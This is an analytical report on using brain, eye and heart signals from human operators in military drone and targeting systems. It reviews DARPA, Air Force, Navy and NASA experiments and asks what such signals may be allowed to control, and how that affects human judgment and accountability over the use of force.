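# Operator monitoring and human judgment in military autonomy

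## What operator monitoring reads and what human judgment requires

Operator monitoring means measuring a person's brain, body, gaze or behaviour while that person supervises or uses a machine. It belongs to neuroergonomics, the study of the brain at work, and researchers in aviation and driving use it to detect when people are overloaded, tired or distracted. Armed forces are also interested because one operator may have to supervise several unmanned aircraft or vehicles at once, and a machine that could detect the operator's overload or surprise could adjust without waiting for an instruction. Such a machine would act on an implicit signal, a measured response that the operator did not intend as an instruction. It is not yet clear whether military systems that work this way preserve human control over force, and someone's responsibility for it, or erode both.

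Suppose an operator is in charge of four armed drones from a console. Three search a valley under their own software while the operator studies video from the fourth. A cap of electrodes records the electrical activity of the operator's brain (electroencephalography, or EEG), a camera under the screen tracks the eyes, and a chest strap records the heartbeat. When something appears in the video, the operator's pupils begin to widen, and within half a second the EEG shows a response typical of a surprising sight. The system might then slow the video, flag the frame, halt a drone's approach, or fire without the operator pressing or saying anything, depending on what its designers allowed.

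Milder versions of this scene already exist as proposals. *Neuro-Secure Manned-Unmanned Teaming* (Samso Pericon, 2026) describes an operator who supervises several unmanned systems over poor communications and under time pressure, while sensors estimate workload and vigilance. The system may simplify the display or recommend handing a task to someone else. Samso Pericon rules out the last version, writing that data on the operator's mental state "should never directly authorize lethal or safety-critical action".

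### The signals

EEG electrodes register the summed activity of thousands of similarly aligned nearby neurons, as Yu, Mu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Technical system of electroencephalography-based brain–computer interface*. Researchers can measure the strength of the rhythms in that recording over a period. The slow theta and alpha rhythms, roughly 4 to 14 cycles a second, tend to shift as mental workload changes. But Brouwer, Zander and colleagues (2015) warn in *Using neurophysiological signals that reflect cognitive or affective state* that if an experimenter raises the workload by putting more objects on a screen, the EEG may change simply because there is more to see.

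Researchers can also look for the P300, a positive swing in voltage in the fraction of a second after a rare or task-relevant event. In the standard experiment, a person watches a series of common stimuli and waits for an uncommon target. *Updating P300* (Polich, 2007) gives 250 to 500 milliseconds after the stimulus as a typical window for measuring the response. The P300 does not identify what the person saw, and a striking, rare distractor evokes a closely related response. The P300 shrinks and comes later when the person's other work gets harder, and it also shrinks when targets follow one another quickly, both conditions that a drone operator would know well. Designers normally repeat the stimulus because a P300 is very difficult to pick out from a single event, as *Online Detection of P300 and Error Potentials in a BCI Speller* explains, but they cannot repeat events in live drone video.

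An error-related potential is a brain response to an action, one's own or a machine's, that the person perceives as wrong or unexpected. *Errare machinale est* (Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán, 2014) describes its usual shape when a machine misreads its user: a positive peak about 200 milliseconds after the person sees the outcome, a larger negative one at about 250, and a larger positive one at about 320. In early experiments, decoders could distinguish this response from the response to a correct action about 80 per cent of the time. The rarity of errors explains part of the response, which is smaller when errors are frequent but persists even when the machine errs half the time. People who only monitor a device also tend to show a weaker response than people who control it, which is a problem for using the signal with supervisors. *Human in the collaborative loop* (Pilacinski, Christ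 and colleagues, 2024) calls the signal's lateness its major weakness, because the robot has to commit the error before the brain can react to it.

Eyes are easier to measure outside a laboratory. *Comparing Eye-Tracking Metrics with the Driver Activity Load Index* (Bend, Gödker and colleagues, 2026) reports that pupils begin to widen 100 to 200 milliseconds after mental effort starts. The widening typically peaks after one or two seconds, according to the hearing study *Binaural Fusion and Listening Effort in Children Who Use Bilateral Cochlear Implants*. Light, emotion, caffeine and lack of sleep also change pupil size. Gaze offers more detail because it shows where a person looks and for how long. Earlier studies linked crowded scenes to short, frequent fixations and hard thinking to long, rare ones. But when Bend and colleagues put 50 people in a driving simulator, visually complex scenes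 produced the fewer, longer fixations usually attributed to thinking, so a designer relying on the earlier studies would have misread these drivers.

Heart rate, which changes over seconds, is no easier to interpret. Fear generally raises it, while unpleasant pictures usually lower it. In Brouwer and colleagues' explanation, bodily responses prepare a person for action rather than express feelings: a threat calls for flight, while a picture calls for stillness and attention. Mental states and signals also do not correspond one to one. Attention can slow the heart and change skin conductance, and relaxation can also slow the heart.

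A harder problem, according to the same paper, is that nobody has firm ground truth for a mental state. If the monitor indicates stress and the operator reports feeling calm, either may be wrong. People outside the field may tend to trust the monitor. Brouwer and colleagues cite an experiment in which non-experts found explanations of psychological phenomena more satisfying when they included irrelevant neuroscience, especially when the explanations were bad.

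"Any given signal from our bodies is ambiguous," Jean Vettel of the US Army Research Laboratory said in AFCEA's *The Army's Newest Technology Is the Human Brain*. Her laboratory addresses this by combining several signals. That should help when each signal is wrong for a different reason, but it helps less when one cause affects several signals at once, as fear can affect both the heart and the pupil.

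### From signal to action

A decoder is a trained algorithm that turns such measurements into an estimate, such as "overloaded" or "target seen". *Neuroadaptive technology enables implicit cursor control based on medial prefrontal cortex activity* (Zander, Krol and colleagues, 2016) describes a decoder that illustrates every step of this process. Volunteers watched a cursor jump from point to point on a grid with a target in one corner. The cursor moved at random at first, and the researchers aimed to steer it using only the volunteers' brain reactions to each jump.

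The researchers recorded from 64 electrodes, sampling 500 times a second. To clean the signal, they reduced it to 100 samples a second and kept only frequencies between 0.1 and 15 cycles a second, which removes slow drift and much of the electrical noise from muscles. They then summarized the recording as a smaller set of numbers, called features. Each feature is one electrode's average voltage over a 50-millisecond window. Eight consecutive windows covered the period from 50 to 450 milliseconds after the jump, giving 64 × 8 = 512 features per jump.

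The classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₁₂x₅₁₂ + b

Here the x's are the features, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant that sets where the dividing line falls. A score on one side of the line counts as "correct movement", and a score on the other side counts as "incorrect". Each volunteer's weights came from a calibration session of 600 random jumps. The researchers trained the classifier only on the clear cases, which were jumps straight towards the target and jumps at least 135 degrees off course. The weights differ from person to person, so every new user needed their own calibration session.

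The software then made a direction more likely after a jump classed as correct and less likely after one classed as incorrect. On a 4 × 4 grid, a random cursor needed 27 jumps to reach the target, the brain-guided cursor needed 13, and a simulated cursor with perfect information needed 10. On a 6 × 6 grid, the figures were 90, 23 and 14. The volunteers did not know that they were influencing anything.

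This is strong evidence that an implicit signal can carry usable information about what a person wants, but weaker evidence that any single reading is reliable. A wrong classification changed the odds only slightly, and the next jump gave another chance to get it right. A system that takes an irreversible step based on one response can't use later responses to correct an error.

Two rates describe how often a decoder errs. Sensitivity is the share of real events that it detects (hits divided by hits plus misses). The false alarm rate is the share of non-events that it wrongly reports as events (false alarms divided by false alarms plus correct rejections). Moving the dividing line to detect more of the operator's real surprises also makes the decoder mistake more blinks and stray thoughts for surprises.

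A single accuracy figure hides this trade-off and the effect of how rare mistakes are. Suppose a decoder of error-related potentials has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a false alarm rate of 20 per cent, and a drone makes 1,000 manoeuvres, of which 50 are mistakes. The decoder catches 40 of the mistakes but also raises 190 false alarms, nearly five for every real one. If half the manoeuvres were mistakes, four in five alarms would be genuine at the same rates. Laboratory tasks often contain far more errors or targets than a working day would, so their results can overstate how well a decoder would work in the field.

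### Active, reactive and passive interfaces

In 2011, Thorsten Zander and Christian Kothe proposed dividing brain-computer interfaces into three types, and much of the field still uses their division. In an active interface, the person deliberately produces a mental command, for instance by imagining a right-hand movement to turn a wheelchair right. A reactive interface picks up the brain's response to a stimulus that the person has chosen to attend to. In the best-known example, the P300 speller, rows and columns of letters flash on a screen, and the computer selects the letter whose flashes evoke a P300 response. A passive interface reads the person's state or spontaneous reactions while the person does something else. *Analyzing Passive BCI Signals to Control Adaptive Automation Devices* describes an early case in which a tracking task moved back and forth between a human and a machine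 according to an index of engagement computed from the human's EEG. This is an example of adaptive automation, which changes how much it does according to the task or the operator's measured state.

For questions of control, interfaces differ in whether people use them intentionally. *Theoretical Perspective on an Ideomotor Brain-Computer Interface* points out that only active and reactive interfaces let people bring about a change intentionally. Passive interfaces do not depend on the user's awareness of what information passes to the machine, according to *Affective Aspects of Perceived Loss of Control*. Interfaces that use error-related potentials are passive because nobody produces these signals on purpose. Chavarriaga and colleagues caution against taking "passive" to mean that the person is idle, because the response strengthens or weakens with the person's engagement in the task.

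The same brain response can belong to different types of interface. A P300 in a speller is close to an instruction, since the user wants that letter and knows what attending to it will do. A P300 from the drone operator, who was only watching video, is a reaction that the software uses. An operator who knows that the system flags whatever provokes a response, and lets it do so, falls between the two. Intentional signals can also be misread, and *On the Applicability of Brain Reading for Predictive Human-Machine Interfaces in Robotics* notes that in active and reactive interfaces, a misclassified brain signal always affects what the machine does.

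### What explicit judgment consists of

Explicit judgment is a deliberate decision by a person who understands what they are authorising and could refuse. For the drone operator, it has five parts. The operator must perceive the vehicle on the screen and anyone near it, and understand what the vehicle probably is and what the weapon would do to it. The operator must then weigh the attack against the harm to bystanders, the chance of a mistake and the option of waiting. Knowingly authorising this particular attack is a separate act. Throughout, the operator must have enough time and a working way to refuse.

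The list overlaps with a legal one. Anna Gielas, a researcher affiliated with the University of Cambridge, wrote on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross in August 2025 that accountability under the law of war depends on whether actions were "deliberate, informed, and voluntary". She added that a decoder makes this harder to establish, because an accidental killing might come from the user's intention, a faulty device or a flaw in the algorithm.

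The cursor experiment shows that some of the five parts can be present without the others. The volunteers saw each jump, understood the goal and judged every movement, pressing one key for "acceptable" and another for "not acceptable". But the software only logged the key presses and used the EEG to steer the cursor, so the volunteers authorised nothing and could not hold back an influence they did not know they had. Zander and colleagues see bypassing the conscious decision as an advantage, since such a decision takes time and may involve "resolving competing interpretations". That is reasonable for a cursor, but in an attack, resolving competing interpretations is a large part of the weighing. Zander and colleagues also warn that relying on automatic, unconscious responses could endanger informed consent, and they want users to have full information about such a system's goals and actions.

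Someone may press "approve" without exercising judgment, either out of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, or because the next request is already waiting. Monitoring might help. Gielas suggests that a passive interface could detect mental overload in one soldier and pass the decision to another who is under less stress. In the AFCEA article, Vettel says that the human is the final arbiter for now, but that the AI might be better placed to arbitrate if a threat appears after a soldier has crossed several time zones. Both would use the operator's state to determine who decides, but Vettel's example goes further by giving the decision to the machine instead of another human.

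Military writers usually describe the human's position as in, on or out of the loop. With a person in the loop, the system cannot attack until that person approves the attack. With a person on the loop, it proceeds by itself while someone watches and can step in. With the person out of the loop, it selects and attacks targets with nobody in a position to intervene. These terms don't specify what the human does in each position, which is one reason diplomats and lawyers argue over a further standard, meaningful human control. The terms are even less adequate when a system acts on implicit signals. If a drone fired in response to the operator's P300, every attack would require a human brain, and a wiring diagram would show a person in the loop, even though that person had approved nothing.

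### Six things a signal may be allowed to do

How much a misreading matters depends on what the designers connect the decoder to. The cases in military research and debate involve six kinds of connection.

| Use of the signal | In the drone scene | After a false alarm | After a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the pace of work | Signs of overload delay the next video feed or pass a drone to a colleague | A capable operator loses time or a drone | An overloaded operator carries on without help |
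| Filter information | The display drops alerts that the software ranks as minor | An alert that mattered may vanish | The screen stays crowded |
| Label targets | A P300 marks the frame as a possible target | A harmless object joins the list of candidates | A real threat stays unmarked |
| Stop or correct a machine | An error-related potential halts a drone's approach | A sound manoeuvre stops | The drone continues its mistake |
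| Fire a weapon | A brain response releases a missile | The missile strikes something nobody chose to attack | The weapon stays on the drone |
| Serve as a record | A log keeps the operator's workload and gaze at the moment of a strike | Investigators find overload where there was none | Investigators find a fit operator who was in fact overwhelmed |

The rows are not ordered by danger. A filter does not control a weapon, but it can determine whether an attack goes ahead by removing the one image that would have made the operator hesitate. In Samso Pericon's account, such effects could spread when a corrupted reading of the operator's state alters the system's estimate of how far the operator relies on the automation, which alters what the automation does and can influence the mission. Labels can have similar knock-on effects if a later system or analyst treats them as findings. A record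 changes nothing at the moment of the strike and may matter most to the operator afterwards. Gielas sees such a record as a way to tell honest error from misconduct, but also as an intrusion into soldiers' private mental states that could enable surveillance and coercion.

Many systems combine several of these uses, and a programme may begin with one and move to another. We use this list to compare the cases that follow. For each case, we ask what the designers let the signal change, what the human could still decide, and who is accountable for the result.

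## Workload sensing for drone operators: Augmented Cognition and the Air Force experiment

In 2001 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a programme to make computers respond to their users' mental state. It was officially called Improving Warfighter Information Intake Under Stress but was usually known as Augmented Cognition. Machines were collecting and sharing information ever faster, while people could take in no more than before, so the programme's managers saw the human as the slow part of the system. They wanted sensors to detect when someone was close to overload and software to rearrange that person's work.

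The programme was also meant to save on staff. *DARPA Improving Warfighter Information Intake Under Stress* (Morrison, Kobus and Brown, 2006) lists among the programme's aims that one person should do the job of two or more, and elsewhere puts the number at three. That goal is in tension with relieving an overloaded operator. If the software frees a third of an operator's attention and the service then assigns them more drones, they end up as busy as before and now depend on the sensors to cope.

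In the first phase, which ended in 2003, 11 research groups tried out 20 "gauges" on a simulated command task. The programme used "gauge" to mean a set of sensors with a decoder attached. The sensors measured everything from EEG and pupil size to posture and the pressure of a hand on a mouse. In the second phase, four industry teams each built a closed loop, in which the gauge's output changed what the user saw, heard or had to do.

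### Four teams and their gains

DARPA gave each team a mental "bottleneck" to relieve and a target for improvement. The table gives each team's main result.

| Team and task | People tested | What the system did | What the team measured | Gain | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeywell: a soldier on foot in a simulated town | 13 students and university staff | Switched on a vibrating belt that pointed the way | Ambushes avoided | 380% | 100% |
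| DaimlerChrysler: a driver on German highways | 5 test drivers | Held back spoken tasks until the driver had capacity for them | Speed and accuracy on those tasks | 108% | 100% |
| Lockheed Martin: a coordinator of Tomahawk cruise missiles | 12 or 15 employees | Postponed less important alerts | New targets covered by redirecting missiles, weighted by difficulty | 642% | 500% |
| Boeing: one operator with 12 simulated drones | 3 engineers | Faded the map, added sounds and marked the next task | Bombs on target | 241% | 100% |

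These groups were small, and few of their members did the job in question. The missile coordinators were Lockheed Martin staff with no expertise in the role, and the report gives their number as 12 in one place and 15 in another. Boeing's result comes from three highly trained engineers.

The percentages also need careful reading. Each team tested the same people with and without the help and reported the change relative to the score without it, so a low starting score inflates the gain. For example, someone who avoids one ambush unaided and two with the belt has improved by 100 per cent. Morrison and colleagues also interpret the percentages inconsistently. They describe Honeywell's 100 per cent gain in understanding messages as a doubling, which is right for an increase. But they describe the 380 per cent gain as nearly four times as many ambushes avoided, when an increase of that size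 would mean 4.8 times as many. They describe Boeing's 241 per cent as "nearly two and a half times", but it should be 3.4 times if it is an increase.

DaimlerChrysler's drivers improved by 72 per cent on visual tasks, short of the 100 per cent goal, although the report's abstract says the team met all its goals. The shortfall is understandable, since the drivers were in real traffic and had little visual attention to spare.

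A more serious problem is that the teams' experiments compared a system with both sensing and help to a system with neither. A belt that points towards the objective should help a lost player whether or not anyone measures the player's heartbeat, and Honeywell's belt, once triggered, stayed on for the rest of the navigation task. To find out what the sensing added, a team would have had to give some people the same help all the time, or at random moments. Morrison and colleagues concede that in several cases it was unclear whether the gains came from stepping in at the right time or simply from better automation and a better interface, but they still call the phase "an unqualified success".

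The same report contains a reasonable argument for sensing. Someone who follows a vibrating belt all day stops learning the terrain, so the belt should come on only when the immediate benefit outweighs that loss. This is a reason to choose the moment well, but a sensor on the body is only one way to do that. Boeing's system turned on its help only when the physiological gauge and a count of the operator's pending tasks agreed. All four teams asked for more "context gauges" like the task count, to track what was happening around the user.

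The systems mostly paced work and filtered information. The missile coordinator still decided which missile to redirect to which target, and the Boeing operator still matched drones to targets. The software controlled when the coordinator received an alert, and rules written beforehand determined which alerts could wait. Boeing's software also recommended the next action by marking it with a red square. An operator could ignore the square, but one with 12 drones and little time has good reason to follow it, and automation bias becomes more likely when help arrives while the operator is under the most strain.

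Boeing later tested six people in the programme's third phase, raising the number of drones from four to eight to 12, then lowering it again. Sensors on the head used infrared light to measure blood oxygen in the brain. Aviation Today reported in December 2005 that, as the readings indicated more work, the software spread a translucent "fog" over the map until only the three most urgent drones and their targets remained clear. The operators also had to study images, assign weapons and authorise attacks. Boeing said it had beaten its goal of halving the loss of aircraft that an operator could have saved. The fog left everything faintly visible, which was safer than deleting items, but the software was still ranking what deserved attention while a person decided whether to attack. If an operator overlooked something in the fog, whoever wrote the ranking would share the blame.

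### Decoders that do not transfer

The teams reported that their gauges detected high workload at least 90 per cent of the time, often within a second. Honeywell's team calculated its figure of 98 per cent afterwards, by checking whether the gauges had responded at points in the game that the designers expected to be demanding. Lockheed Martin likewise checked its classifier against the busy and quiet periods it had written into the simulation. Neither method establishes that a particular person was overloaded at a particular moment, because a classifier may only have learned to recognise a busy screen and hand activity.

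How well the gauges worked also depended heavily on the person and the task. A gauge that worked well for one team sometimes worked poorly for another, and some that looked robust in the first phase were of little use in the second. For about one participant in five, the EEG activity of interest fell outside the frequency bands the engineers had set in advance. Teams that applied general filters, or mistakenly used filters trained on someone else, consistently got poorer results.

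The teams noticed that the useful frequencies seemed to drift even in the same person after somewhere between 40 minutes and three hours, though this was an informal observation and nobody could explain it. Boeing's engineers complained that they had to retrain their network too often, perhaps every few hours. Setting up the sensors took about an hour per session, and calibrating a gauge took 10 to 45 minutes. Lockheed Martin's system lost much of its performance if a single sensor failed.

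*Operator State Estimation for Adaptive Aiding in Uninhabited Combat Air Vehicles* (2005) found a similar spread under more controlled conditions. Christopher Russell, then a doctoral student at the Air Force Institute of Technology, recorded the physiology of six operators as they performed single parts of a drone mission. He trained decoders to recognise different kinds of mental demand, such as remembering words, remembering positions or overall workload. Their accuracy ranged from 59 to 91 per cent, depending on the kind of demand. A small neural network, which can learn curved boundaries between categories, did better than other types of classifier in 58 to 80 per cent of the comparisons.

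Neural networks caused a different difficulty in the DARPA programme. The teams that ignored the theory behind the individual gauges and fed all the readings into a network got better performance, but nobody could then tell which aspect of the user's mental activity had triggered the help. Morrison and colleagues worry that a change in the display may confuse users who don't understand the reason for it. The lack of explanation also makes it harder to assign responsibility. Suppose a network with an outdated calibration holds back a warning, so the coordinator never sees it. An investigator may be unable to establish why the network did so. The remaining candidates for blame are whoever calibrated the system, the engineers who classed the warning as minor and the commander who gave one person the work of three.

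The designers could perhaps accept slower systems. The report suggests that reacting to changes in workload within seconds may have little practical value, since an operator's load rises and falls all the time. But it also points out that the prototypes helped too late, because the user had to be overloaded, or nearly so, before they responded.

### Approval by the pilot, and the Army's turn to training

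A Navy laboratory working for the same programme ran a simulated strike mission in which up to eight participants had 10 minutes to find and destroy as many as four enemy tanks while avoiding surface-to-air missiles. The software could offer to release chaff, the metal strips that confuse radar, or to turn the sensors towards a target, but Aviation Today reported that the pilot had to approve every such intervention. Each participant flew four missions with the software's help and four without it. According to early figures, targeting increased by 200 per cent and there were no attacks on friendly forces.

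Those results were incomplete, and because the laboratory deployed the interventions at random during the assisted missions, they can indicate whether the help was useful but not whether monitoring the pilot's brain added anything. The approval rule does show that a physiological sensor can trigger an offer of help and leave the person to accept or refuse it. The drawback is that the person has to make this decision when the system estimates that they are already overloaded.

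Researchers at the British defence company QinetiQ dealt with this by letting pilots choose their level of automation while planning the mission. The simulated fighter cockpit had six levels, from fully manual to fully automatic, and added automation in flight as workload rose. Six pilots flew six missions each, and the system seemed to improve survival, although QinetiQ's lead investigator wanted more trials to confirm it. A choice made calmly on the ground may well be better than one made under fire. But the automation could include the master arm switch, which readies an aircraft's weapons, and a pilot who agrees to that in advance does so without having seen any particular target.

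Richard Edwards, who managed the work at Boeing, said in 2005 that he would be amazed to see it in complex operational displays within 10 years. Aviation Today pointed out that software could instead compare a pilot's progress through a set of tasks with the ideal rate and offer help when needed, without sensors on the body, which would cost less and be more reliable.

The Army continued the work after DARPA's programme ended, but with a different emphasis. According to AFCEA's *Army Uses Advanced Systems to Understand What Soldiers Know*, the original plan was to tell commanders how much their team leaders were dealing with, so that a message could wait or go to the second in command. The system could show a soldier's condition as a colour. Green meant that the soldier was doing well, yellow that there was room for more information, red that the soldier was fully engaged, and blue, in the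 words of project manager Henry Girolamo, "I'm numb". The signal informs another person, who decides what to do. Girolamo's condition for deployment was therefore that experts first judge the information good enough for commanders to change how they communicated.

The researchers could not yet make that judgment for soldiers in combat. Movement adds noise to the readings, and Girolamo said "you can't tell soldiers to" keep still. To know what a reading meant, the researchers also had to watch and film the soldiers and interview them afterwards, very little of which they could do in battle. So the Army began using the sensors mainly in training exercises, where staff could compare the recordings with a video replay. Girolamo expected vehicle crews to be easier to measure than soldiers on foot, since they process a lot of information while sitting fairly still. People who fly drones from a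 console work in the same way.

### The Air Force experiment

Glenn Wilson had advocated estimating an operator's state for years and sponsored Russell's dissertation. In 2007 the two Air Force researchers published *Performance Enhancement in an Uninhabited Air Vehicle Task Using Psychophysiologically Determined Adaptive Aiding*. *Performance Enhancement* included the control that the DARPA teams had lacked, and it remains one of the clearest tests of whether a machine can usefully help a drone operator without being asked.

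The mission was to suppress enemy air defences with four simulated drones. In Russell's version of the simulator, radar images of the ground arrived as the drones flew in, and the operator had to pick out targets such as missile batteries and mark where the weapons should land. If the operator did not finish before the aircraft reached its release point, the attack failed. Meanwhile, the operator had to diagnose and correct faults that the drones developed.

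Wilson and Russell tested 10 volunteers. They trained a neural network for each volunteer to distinguish high workload from low using that person's EEG, heart and eye data. When the network classified a volunteer as overloaded, the system halved the vehicle's speed and displayed a list of pending problems. With this help, successful weapon releases rose from 30 to 80 per cent.

The rise in the success rate from 30 to 80 per cent is a gain of 50 percentage points. In the DARPA programme's terms, it is an improvement of about 167 per cent, because 80 is 2.67 times 30. The failure rate fell from 70 to 20 per cent, a reduction of about 71 per cent. This example is useful for judging the DARPA figures because all three numbers describe the same change, and the underlying rates are far more informative than any of them.

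Slowing an aircraft to half speed gives its operator more time, which might improve performance whatever triggers the slowdown, so the researchers also gave help at random moments. In Russell's dissertation, help triggered by the operator's physiology cut missed weapon releases by 67 per cent, while operators who received help at random times did no better than those who received none. This is good evidence that timing matters and that the physiological signals carried usable information about when to help.

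The result is weaker evidence that the system needs physiological signals. Random timing is a weak baseline. Software could also have slowed the aircraft whenever a radar image was open and several faults were waiting, which might have caught most of the same moments without electrodes or individual calibration. The 2007 experiment was also small, and some of its comparisons did not reach statistical significance. The size of the increase from 30 to 80 per cent is therefore uncertain, even if its direction is believable.

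For human control, the most important finding is that the help did not change which targets people selected. The network altered the speed of an aircraft and the presentation of some faults, but it did not determine what counted as a missile battery, mark aim points or release weapons. Operators applied the same standards as before and had more time to apply them. The system supported the part of explicit judgment that automation most often restricts, which is having enough time to decide.

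The help also increased the number of targets destroyed, because the operators had been failing mainly for lack of time. A system can therefore leave the choice of target to a person and still make attacks more frequent. An armed force that adopted the system would get more strikes from each operator, and if it responded by adding drones, it would use up the time the system had saved.

Russell also counted a missed weapon release as a failed mission, so an operator who used the extra seconds to notice something doubtful in the image and hold fire would have scored the same as one who ran out of time. Boeing's count of bombs on target has the same flaw. These experiments can show that operators completed more attacks, but not that they became better at deciding against one. A workload decoder also could not measure whether an operator's approval was informed.

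Slowing the aircraft could cause problems outside a simulator. A drone that flies at half speed towards air defences spends twice as long within their range, and other aircraft may depend on it arriving on time. After a false alarm, a capable operator would have to explain a delay that nobody had chosen. A fairly simple remedy would be to let the operator or a commander see the slowdown and cancel it. The human would then keep control over the pace as well as the target, but would also have one more thing to watch.

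### Automation invoked by EEG or by the operator

Operators could also ask for help themselves, rather than have a system sense when they need it. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues compared the two approaches in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, which NASA funded. Student volunteers performed several flight-like tasks at once. They kept a moving circle centred with a joystick, kept two fuel tanks at the right level and watched for failures in an automated system. The joystick task could switch between manual and automatic.

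In the first experiment the EEG controlled the switching through an index of engagement:

index = 20 × beta ÷ (alpha + theta)

Alpha and theta are the strengths of the slow EEG rhythms, and beta is the strength of a faster one, at 13 to 22 cycles a second. A higher index indicates greater engagement. The software calculated the index over the previous 20 seconds, updated it every two seconds, and switched the joystick task on and off to keep engagement steady.

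Each volunteer in this group had a "yoked" partner, who received the same sequence of switches but whose own EEG had no effect. If matching automation to a person's brain activity helps, the partners should do worse, but they did not do significantly worse on any of the three tasks or report more workload. The only difference was in how well people remembered the readings on surrounding dials. Among the partners, those who tended to trust automation too readily remembered less than those who did not, but this gap disappeared in the group whose own EEG drove the switching.

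In the second experiment, volunteers could press a key to automate the joystick task for 10 seconds, and yoked partners again received the same automation at the same times. The volunteers who controlled the key made larger errors in managing the fuel than their partners, with an average score of 183 against 128, and rated their workload higher, at 73 out of 100 against 61. Since both groups had the same automation, the difference probably came from having to decide when to use it. People who pressed the key more often also steered less accurately. Bailey and colleagues suggest that the decisions distracted them, but they may equally have pressed it more often because they were struggling.

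In a direct comparison, the group with EEG-driven automation reported about 20 per cent less workload than the group with the key, but no difference in performance was statistically significant. The workload result is less certain because it comes from comparing two separate experiments, and the fixed 10 seconds may have made the key unattractive. Most people with the key used automation only about 7 per cent of the time.

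Prinzel, Pope and colleagues (2001), in *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation*, had obtained a more favourable result with a similar system. They divided 36 people among EEG-driven switching, yoked switching and a random schedule. The group whose own EEG drove the switching steered more accurately and reported less workload than the other two. Three members of that team also worked on the later comparison, so the conflicting results did not come from rival research groups. With groups this small, a modest real benefit could easily appear in one experiment and not in the next.

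The argument for letting the signal trigger automation is thus mainly that it saves the operator effort. An operator who must notice the overload, choose a remedy and press a key has more work to do when already overloaded. The Navy's approval rule has the same drawback, although approving a suggestion should take less effort than thinking of it. For a joystick task, the effort saved is probably worth more than the control given up, since a badly timed switch does little harm and soon reverses. The tradeoff changes when an intervention affects whether an attack goes ahead, because the effort of deciding is then part of the operator's job.

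### Gaze cues for a mission commander in 2026

Recent work has used eye tracking to direct attention rather than to hand over tasks. In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) put 25 volunteers in charge of a simulated convoy. Most of the volunteers came from military training programmes at a US university. Three computer-simulated operators each flew a drone to search for missile sites along the route. Each volunteer acted as mission commander, watching several large displays, and could hold the convoy, reroute it, reassign the drones or call on a radar aircraft.

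An eye tracker below the main map recorded gaze 60 times a second. If the commander did not notice an important event within three seconds, such as the loss of a drone or the convoy entering missile range, the display showed a message, a colour change or a flashing box. No cue appeared if the commander was already looking at the relevant area. Each volunteer completed one scenario with these cues and one without, with the order balanced across volunteers. Twice in each scenario, the researchers called the volunteer away to do another task, then brought them back just as they had to make a decision about the convoy.

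Participants performed significantly better with the cues, and 88 per cent did not notice them. The eye tracker was a simpler sensor, but it could not be calibrated for two participants, so their data were incomplete.

Here the signal could only add a true and relevant piece of information to the screen, and the commander still chose what to do about it. This leaves the commander with more to judge from than Boeing's fog, which drew attention by obscuring other things. But people who do not notice a cue cannot allow for the software having chosen it. That hardly matters while the cues are accurate. If the software repeatedly emphasised one threat and missed another, the commander would have little reason to suspect it, and might later defend a judgment as their own when the display had steered it. Telling commanders beforehand how the cues work and logging when they appear would address much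 of this with little effort.

The experiment compared gaze-triggered cues only with no cues, so it has the same gap as the DARPA tests. Flashing a warning for every important change might have worked just as well. However, Jei and colleagues cite earlier findings that very conspicuous warnings can annoy people and harm their performance, which is a fair reason to show fewer.

Gaze is also an imperfect guide to what someone has understood. People can look straight at something and fail to see it, and Jei and colleagues give this inattentional blindness as one reason commanders need help. Yet their system withholds its cue when the commander's eyes are already in the right place. In their data, longer and more frequent fixations on critical areas went with poorer performance, so a commander who keeps staring at the right part of the map may be having trouble with it and would get no cue.

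## Finding threats from brain responses: DARPA's threat warning system

The systems tested on drone operators changed the pace of work or the look of a display, but the operators still picked out the targets themselves. In 2008 DARPA launched the Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System, a programme that used brain responses to pick out targets. A soldier in an EEG cap watched images flash past too quickly to study, and a decoder used a brain signal called the P300 to identify which images might show a threat.

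DARPA wanted to help troops who watch open ground without drones or advanced radar. Through binoculars they see only a small part of the scene at a time, and they get tired. DARPA's announcement of its results, *Linking human brainwaves, improved sensors and cognitive algorithms to improve target detection* (2012), puts the miss rate with binoculars, cameras and portable radars at 47 per cent or more. Software can scan a whole landscape without tiring, but it also flags a lot of harmless movement. DARPA planned to use software to find anything that might matter and human vision to discard most of it.

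Northrop Grumman won a $6.7 million contract for the first phase of a helmet-based design, which it expected to give soldiers up to 20 minutes' advantage over an enemy (Northrop Grumman, 2008). HRL Laboratories, a research company owned by Boeing and General Motors, developed the system that DARPA took through final tests. Microwave Journal's *HRL to Continue Work on Bio-inspired Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System* describes an early prototype that covered only 20 degrees of the horizon.

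### From the camera to the label

The final kit had a tripod-mounted 120-megapixel video camera with a 120-degree field of view. Software searched the video for possible targets and cut out a small picture of each. The soldier saw about ten of these pictures a second, one after another in the same place, a method called rapid serial visual presentation.

*Optimal Rapid Serial Visual Presentation (RSVP) Spacing and Fusion* (Khosla, Keegan and Martin, 2016), an HRL patent that came out of the DARPA contract, describes the decoding. For each picture, the software extracts about one second of EEG, starting when the picture appears. A classifier, calibrated beforehand on pictures whose contents the engineers know, then gives the picture a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the software labels the picture as containing an item of interest.

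The timing has to be exact. Each picture stays up for a tenth of a second, so by the time the P300 develops, the soldier is already looking at a picture two to five pictures later. One second of EEG also contains responses to many other pictures.

An abrupt change of scene can also evoke a P300. Khosla, Huber and Bhattacharyya (2014), in *System for optimal rapid serial visual presentation (RSVP)*, propose putting similar pictures next to each other to avoid this "false P300 signal". The order in which the soldier sees the pictures therefore affects which ones are labeled.

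### What the field tests measured

DARPA tested the system in Arizona desert, tropical terrain in Hawaii and open ground in California. The camera and software alone produced 810 false alarms an hour. When a person in an EEG cap viewed the pictures, false alarms fell to five an hour, "out of a total of 2,304 target events per hour", and the system recognised 91 per cent of targets. Adding a commercial radar raised detection to 100 per cent, though DARPA gave no false alarm figure for that combination.

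The drop in false alarms could give a soldier time to judge each alert carefully, much as slowing the drones gave operators more time in the Air Force experiment. At 810 false alarms an hour, a soldier would face one about every four and a half seconds and could not examine any of them properly. At five an hour, they come about 12 minutes apart.

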